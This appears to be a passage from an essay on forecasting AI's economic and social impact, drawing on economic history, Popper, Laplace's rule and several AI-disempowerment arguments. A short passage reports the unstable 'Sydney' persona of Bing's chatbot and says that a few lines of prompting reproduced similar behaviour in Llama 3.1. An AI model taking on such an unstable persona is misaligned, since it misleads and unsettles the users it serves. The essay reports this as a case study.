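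Current evidence supports them on the size of the gap between capability and results. In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, or about 6 percentage points a year. Electric motors spread more slowly through American factories after 1899, at a little over 2 points a year, but the two measures are very different. Motors counted only for the power they supplied, while a firm can count as an AI user if it uses a chatbot for one task.

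Software is a better test, because programmers adopted AI early and have no factories to rebuild. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Those figures would be consistent if writing code were 36% of the work needed for a release, and the rest of the work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, took as long as before. Making the coding 2.8 times as fast would then produce 30% more releases. The results look much like the early years of electric motors, when factories installed the new machines but kept their old arrangement.

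They can't show how long releases will keep lagging behind code. If AI can take over testing and planning as well, releases should start to catch up within a few years. If they don't, even though AI systems can do those tasks in trials, that would be strong evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Even if the gap closed quickly in software, that would be weak evidence about how quickly AI will change hospitals.

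### Institutions can change before output does

Between 1760 and 1830, steam added almost nothing to growth, but factories began to replace work at home. People who had spun and woven in their own cottages, at hours they chose, now worked hours set by an employer. Judging the new machines by national productivity would have missed one of the largest changes in working life for centuries.

Predicting how fast output will grow is therefore different from predicting how power and institutions will change, and evidence for one prediction may have no bearing on the other. For example, a bank could let software decide every loan without lending any more money. Changes in power and institutions are also harder to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 wrote a forecast of AI up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but most of his predictions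 about its effects on society were not, as he later accepted.

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari is mainly concerned with power. He argues against the belief that more information brings people closer to the truth. Information connects people, he says, and a large society needs it to create order as well as to discover facts. To build an atomic bomb, a government needs correct physics and thousands of people who obey orders, and a myth can persuade those people as well as a fact can. Writing, printing and radio all helped people organise in this way, but people still decided what to write and broadcast. Harari considers AI the first information technology that can make decisions and create ideas by itself. On this view, an algorithm that chooses which posts millions of people see is doing an editor's job.

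Historians often complain that Harari supports very broad claims with a few vivid episodes, and his treatment of printing shows why. He contrasts a witch-hunting manual, the *Malleus Maleficarum*, with Copernicus's book on astronomy, which sold poorly by comparison. But printers first issued the manual in the 1480s, and witch trials peaked only between about 1560 and 1630, when religious war and weak courts also contributed to them. Owen Gingerich, a historian of astronomy, tracked down some 600 early copies of Copernicus's book and found that leading astronomers had filled many of them with notes, so the book could change science without selling well. These examples weaken Harari's account of printing more than his general point, since printing clearly did spread falsehoods along with knowledge.

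There is another objection to his claim that AI is unprecedented. *Technohybridism* (2026) cites the view of Henry Farrell and colleagues that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, comparable to writing, markets and bureaucracies. Markets set prices that no individual chose, and a government office can reject an application even when no official there wanted to. People have long lived with such impersonal decisions, and have spent centuries developing courts, elections and regulators to correct them. That history is a reason to expect that institutions will adapt to AI, but that it will take time.

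### Machines in the collective brain

In 2023, Levin Brinkmann and colleagues developed a related idea called machine culture. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises their argument that machines now help to vary culture, pass it on and select what survives. AI systems produce new strategies and scientific results, chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommendation systems affect whom people learn from. The printing presses Dittmar studied made copying much cheaper, but they did not generate new texts.

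In 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake, and professionals later studied its games for new ideas. A discovery like that lasts only if people can learn it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) tested this by passing strategies along chains of human learners and running a simulation. People understood and kept the machine's strategies when the strategies were easy enough to teach and learners could see that they worked. This matches Henrich's model, in which groups lose skills that are too hard to copy. An AI system might discover a great deal that nobody can learn, and people would then depend on the system instead of becoming more skilled.

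*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that if AI systems increasingly learn from one another's output, ideas that are easy for them to process and repeat could spread at the expense of others. A small example is "Sydney", the unstable personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it at length, and their writing entered the data used to train later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. No one had planned this, and the harm was slight.

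*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and claims that AI could in principle replace people in producing, choosing and spreading culture. It argues that a culture has always depended on the people who carry it, so one that ruined them tended to disappear too, whereas a culture carried by machines could survive the harm it did to people. For now, people still choose which AI systems to use. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) treats this as another process of selection, in which human preferences influence how machines behave. That influence is weaker when an employer or a platform chooses for them.

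## Can anyone forecast from so few historical cases?

AI's effects will depend partly on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that this kind of dependence makes it impossible to predict history at all. He gave the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book directed against theories, such as Marx's, that claimed to have found laws of historical development. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out its steps, which come down to these:

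1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper supported the second premise by pointing out that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If someone in 1957 had fully understood how the internet would work, that knowledge would already have existed in 1957.

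Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people don't know yet, then nobody knows it, but that doesn't prove any surprises are coming, though the article accepts that they almost certainly are. More usefully, it argues that people can be ignorant of many discoveries and still know something about the future. Around 1900, for example, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

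Popper allowed for a good deal of prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will follow") from prophecies ("Y will happen"). Astronomers can turn conditional predictions into a prophecy of an eclipse because the solar system is isolated and repeats the same movements, but human societies are neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. For example, the acceleration of population growth ended with the demographic transition.

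Davidson's estimate of explosive growth combines the two kinds of prediction that Popper distinguished. The claim that sufficiently capable AI would make growth explode is a conditional prediction, which Popper's argument doesn't rule out. The claim that such AI will arrive before 2100 is a prediction about future knowledge. Davidson gave each claim a probability instead of asserting it, and a person can estimate the probability of an invention without knowing how it will work. But the estimate needs a basis. An insurer can price fire cover without knowing which house will burn because there are records of thousands of similar houses that have burned before.

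### Two transitions in one world

History provides far fewer cases. In a passage that Farnam Street quotes, Popper compares human history to a single caterpillar. However closely someone watches it, they won't learn that it is about to become a butterfly. People who have seen other caterpillars turn into butterflies know what to expect, but nobody has seen another civilisation go through an industrial revolution and what comes after it.

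The best reply is that some parts of the world developed independently. People in the Americas took up farming and built cities without any contact with the Old World, so the change to farming was not a single accident. Industrialisation, however, began in Britain, and other countries copied it before they could show whether they would have industrialised on their own.

A rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of what two cases are worth. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is:

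(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Suppose farming and industry are the only two transitions since 10,000 BC, and each doubling of world product counts as a trial. Roodman's figures give about 16 doublings so far, so the chance of a third transition during the next doubling is 3/18, or 17%. If it doesn't happen, the chance falls to 3/19 in the following doubling, and then to 3/20. At present growth rates, world product would double about three times before 2100, which gives a 40% chance of another transition by then.

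However, the rule does not require the trials to be doublings. The table repeats the calculation with two other units, using the population figures and projections given earlier.

| What counts as one trial | Trials since 10,000 BC | Trials left before 2100 | Chance of a third transition by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 480 | 3 | 2% |
| One doubling of world product | 16 | 3 | 40% |
| 240 billion years of human life, added up over everyone alive | 7 | 3 | 66% |

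The same two events give a chance of 2% if time is counted in calendar years and 66% if it is counted in years of human life. The choice of unit depends on what causes transitions. Counting calendar years assumes that a transition was as likely in a year when 4 million people were alive as it is now. Counting years of human life assumes, as Kremer did, that change comes from people having ideas. This gives the higher chance because about half of all the human life between 10,000 BC and 2100 should fall after 1950.

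The odds remain uncertain even with the unit settled. On Laplace's assumptions, two transitions in 16 doublings imply a 90% probability that the true chance per doubling lies between 5% and 33%. Over three doublings, that range becomes 14% to 69%. The estimate also depends on how many transitions one counts. If only the Industrial Revolution qualifies, the 40% estimate falls to 28%. If the Industrial Revolution was two jumps, as in one version of Hanson's model, it rises to 51%. None of these figures is based on evidence about AI in particular.

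### What a steady century can rule out

The historical sample is too small to support either a confident forecast of explosive growth or a confident denial of it. Davidson's Open Philanthropy report calls this "the ignorance story". Growth has sped up greatly before, nobody fully understands why, and 120 years of steady growth in the richest countries is too short a record to rule out another increase. Davidson would give the steady trend more weight for the near future, because its data are recent and good, and the long acceleration more weight for later decades.

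A forecaster in 1500 with perfect records would have seen that world population had grown by an average of about 0.06% a year over the previous fifteen centuries. That record was more than twelve times as long as Davidson's 120 years, yet the growth rate then tripled over the next two and a half centuries. But the comparison again depends on whether the record is measured in years or doublings. Population doubled only 1.3 times in those fifteen centuries, while income per person in the richest countries has doubled more than three times since 1900.

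The steady century would be much stronger evidence if economists could explain what keeps growth steady. Charles Jones proposed that constant population growth explains this, but Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while growth in income per person barely changed. Most other theories give steady growth only if some quantity has exactly the right value. Pietro Peretto's 2020 model avoids this requirement. In it, new firms keep appearing and spread research spending more thinly, which stops growth from accelerating. But the model also implies that firms should multiply faster than people, and Davidson notes that many industries have instead become more concentrated.

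If past changes in growth mean that it might rise, they also mean that it might fall or reverse, and Roodman includes both possibilities. Kahneman and Tversky's advice to take the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases, works well for someone planning a railway, who can find out how late and how far over budget hundreds of other railways were. With only two cases, the outside view is mainly a protection against assuming that the present is normal.

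### Stories that make the future look settled

Fisher and Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, think arguments about AI's long-term effects are mostly arguments about history, even when engineers make them. In *Making AI Inevitable*, they call people who expect human-level AI to remake society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider the change certain, and weak ones consider it probable.

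People who are certain that advanced AI is coming usually base that certainty on a curve of past progress. In 1983, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that people could be surer of a technological singularity than of the process that would produce it, which he thought unimportant. Kurzweil extends his law of accelerating progress back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity humanity's destiny. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, avoids such language, but Fisher and Severini argue that he still gives "technology" a fate of its own. All three tell a story about the past instead of explaining how anyone will build the machines.

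Fisher and Severini suspect that the same story influences people who reject it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in 2014 and relied on surveys of experts. But in the more recent survey only 31% of those asked replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. Many may have taken part because they already believed in the singularity. This is a good reason to distrust the figures, though it doesn't show that the respondents were wrong.

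Sceptics also rely on particular curves. Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, believes that growth under competition nearly always follows an S-curve, which rises quickly and then levels off. In 2005 he fitted one to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92%. Although Modis had presented his forecast as a rough illustration, the error shows that assuming a ceiling is no safer than assuming there isn't one.

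According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to answer three questions that science can't settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how much of the past to use, and whether progress will speed up, hold steady or stagnate. They are right that science can't settle how much of the past to use, which is the same problem as choosing a unit for Laplace's rule. Whether a machine can be intelligent matters less for growth than they suggest, because a machine that designs a better battery adds to output whether or not it is intelligent. The studies of research productivity show that the third question can be answered at least partly by measurement.

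They also argue that belief in the story can help make it come true. If governments and companies think powerful AI is inevitable, each has a reason to build it before its rivals do. Their race brings powerful AI closer, even if the historical argument that started the race was poor.

### Did history have to follow this path?

Science News' *‘The Dawn of Everything’ rewrites 40,000 years of human history* summarises the usual story of human development, in which small bands of equals took up farming about 12,000 years ago, their numbers grew, and they formed tribes, then chiefdoms, then bureaucratic states. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow reject this fixed sequence.

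Graeber and Wengrow use Stonehenge as an example in *How to change the course of human history*. They write that people in Britain had adopted farming from the continent, but around 3300 BC gave up growing cereals, went back to gathering hazelnuts, and built great monuments in the period that followed. In a theory of stages, people don't go backwards, and those who do aren't expected to organise large projects. According to Chicago Review, rejecting the idea that farming inevitably leads to state rule is central to their book *The Dawn of Everything*.

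In *Resetting History's Dial?*, the historian Scheidel (2022) praises the book's attention to the long period before writing and its doubts about equating states with civilisation. But he argues that it overstates the influence of ideas on events and so can't explain the broad direction of human development. That direction is hard to deny, since farmers eventually replaced foragers across most of the habitable world and states formed independently in both hemispheres. A reviewer in Inference also worries that the book's narrative may go further than the facts support.

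Both sides can be right, because many communities chose their own way of life for centuries while the world as a whole moved towards farming, cities and states. Graeber and Wengrow's evidence therefore weakens forecasts of how people will live more than forecasts of total output. If one society could build monuments while gathering hazelnuts for food, we can't be confident about which institutions will accompany advanced AI.

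### Competition between groups

The political scientist Allan Dafoe proposes a limited form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. He argues that this view can hold at a large scale, giving the world a direction, even where communities have real choices at a small scale, because groups compete economically and militarily. Groups that reject a powerful technology may prosper for a while, but over time they tend either to lose ground to groups that adopt it or to adopt it themselves to avoid defeat. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism.

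Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries, until American steam warships arrived in 1853 and made the policy impossible to maintain. Within a few decades Japan had railways, factories and a modern navy. Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* argues more generally that greater competition between states speeds the adoption of new technology, because leaders fear attack or coercion.

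On this account, a people far from any stronger rival could live on hazelnuts indefinitely. The theory also has limits that matter for AI. Competition favours whatever helps a group against its rivals, which may not raise world output. It works too slowly and loosely for the theory to predict when a change will happen, and it can't select a technology that nobody has invented.

Dafoe expects competition to push AI forward, as do Fisher and Severini, but they differ over how much choice the competitors have. If the race depends mainly on a belief that AI is inevitable, more doubt would slow it down. If it depends on what powerful AI can do for an army or an economy, a government that dropped out because of its doubts would still face rivals who had stayed in. It would need an agreement with them and a way to check that they kept it.

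### How earlier forecasts have done

Four of the best-known extrapolations can now be compared, although only two are old enough for a verdict.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What can be judged so far |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1904 and 1909 | Power from coal keeps doubling every ten years; thought reaches its limit in 1921 or about 2025 | Wrong on power, which grew perhaps 60-fold in the twentieth century instead of 1,024-fold. The limit of thought is too vague to check |
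| Von Foerster, 1960 | World population becomes infinite in November 2026 | Wrong. The total stayed close to the curve for about thirty years, but population is now about 8.3 billion and growing more slowly |
| Morris, 2010 | Eastern and Western development scores meet in 2103 at about 5,000 points | Too early to say |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output becomes infinite, with a median date of 2047 | Behind schedule. The curve requires growth of 8–9% in 2026, and the International Monetary Fund expects 3.1% |

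Adams and von Foerster both extended a trend beyond the conditions that had produced it, as Popper would have predicted. Their failures don't prove that Roodman's curve will fail too. By Laplace's rule, two failures in two attempts give only a 75% chance that the next one fails, and even that may be too high, since people may remember these forecasts because they failed. Those who expected less change have no better record, since von Foerster's formula predicted population better than most demographers did for thirty years.

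Roodman's forecast will be easier to judge in 2035, when the world economy would have to be growing by about 15% a year to reach infinity in 2047. If growth is still near 3% then, anyone who refits the curve will almost certainly get a later date, as people have for decades.
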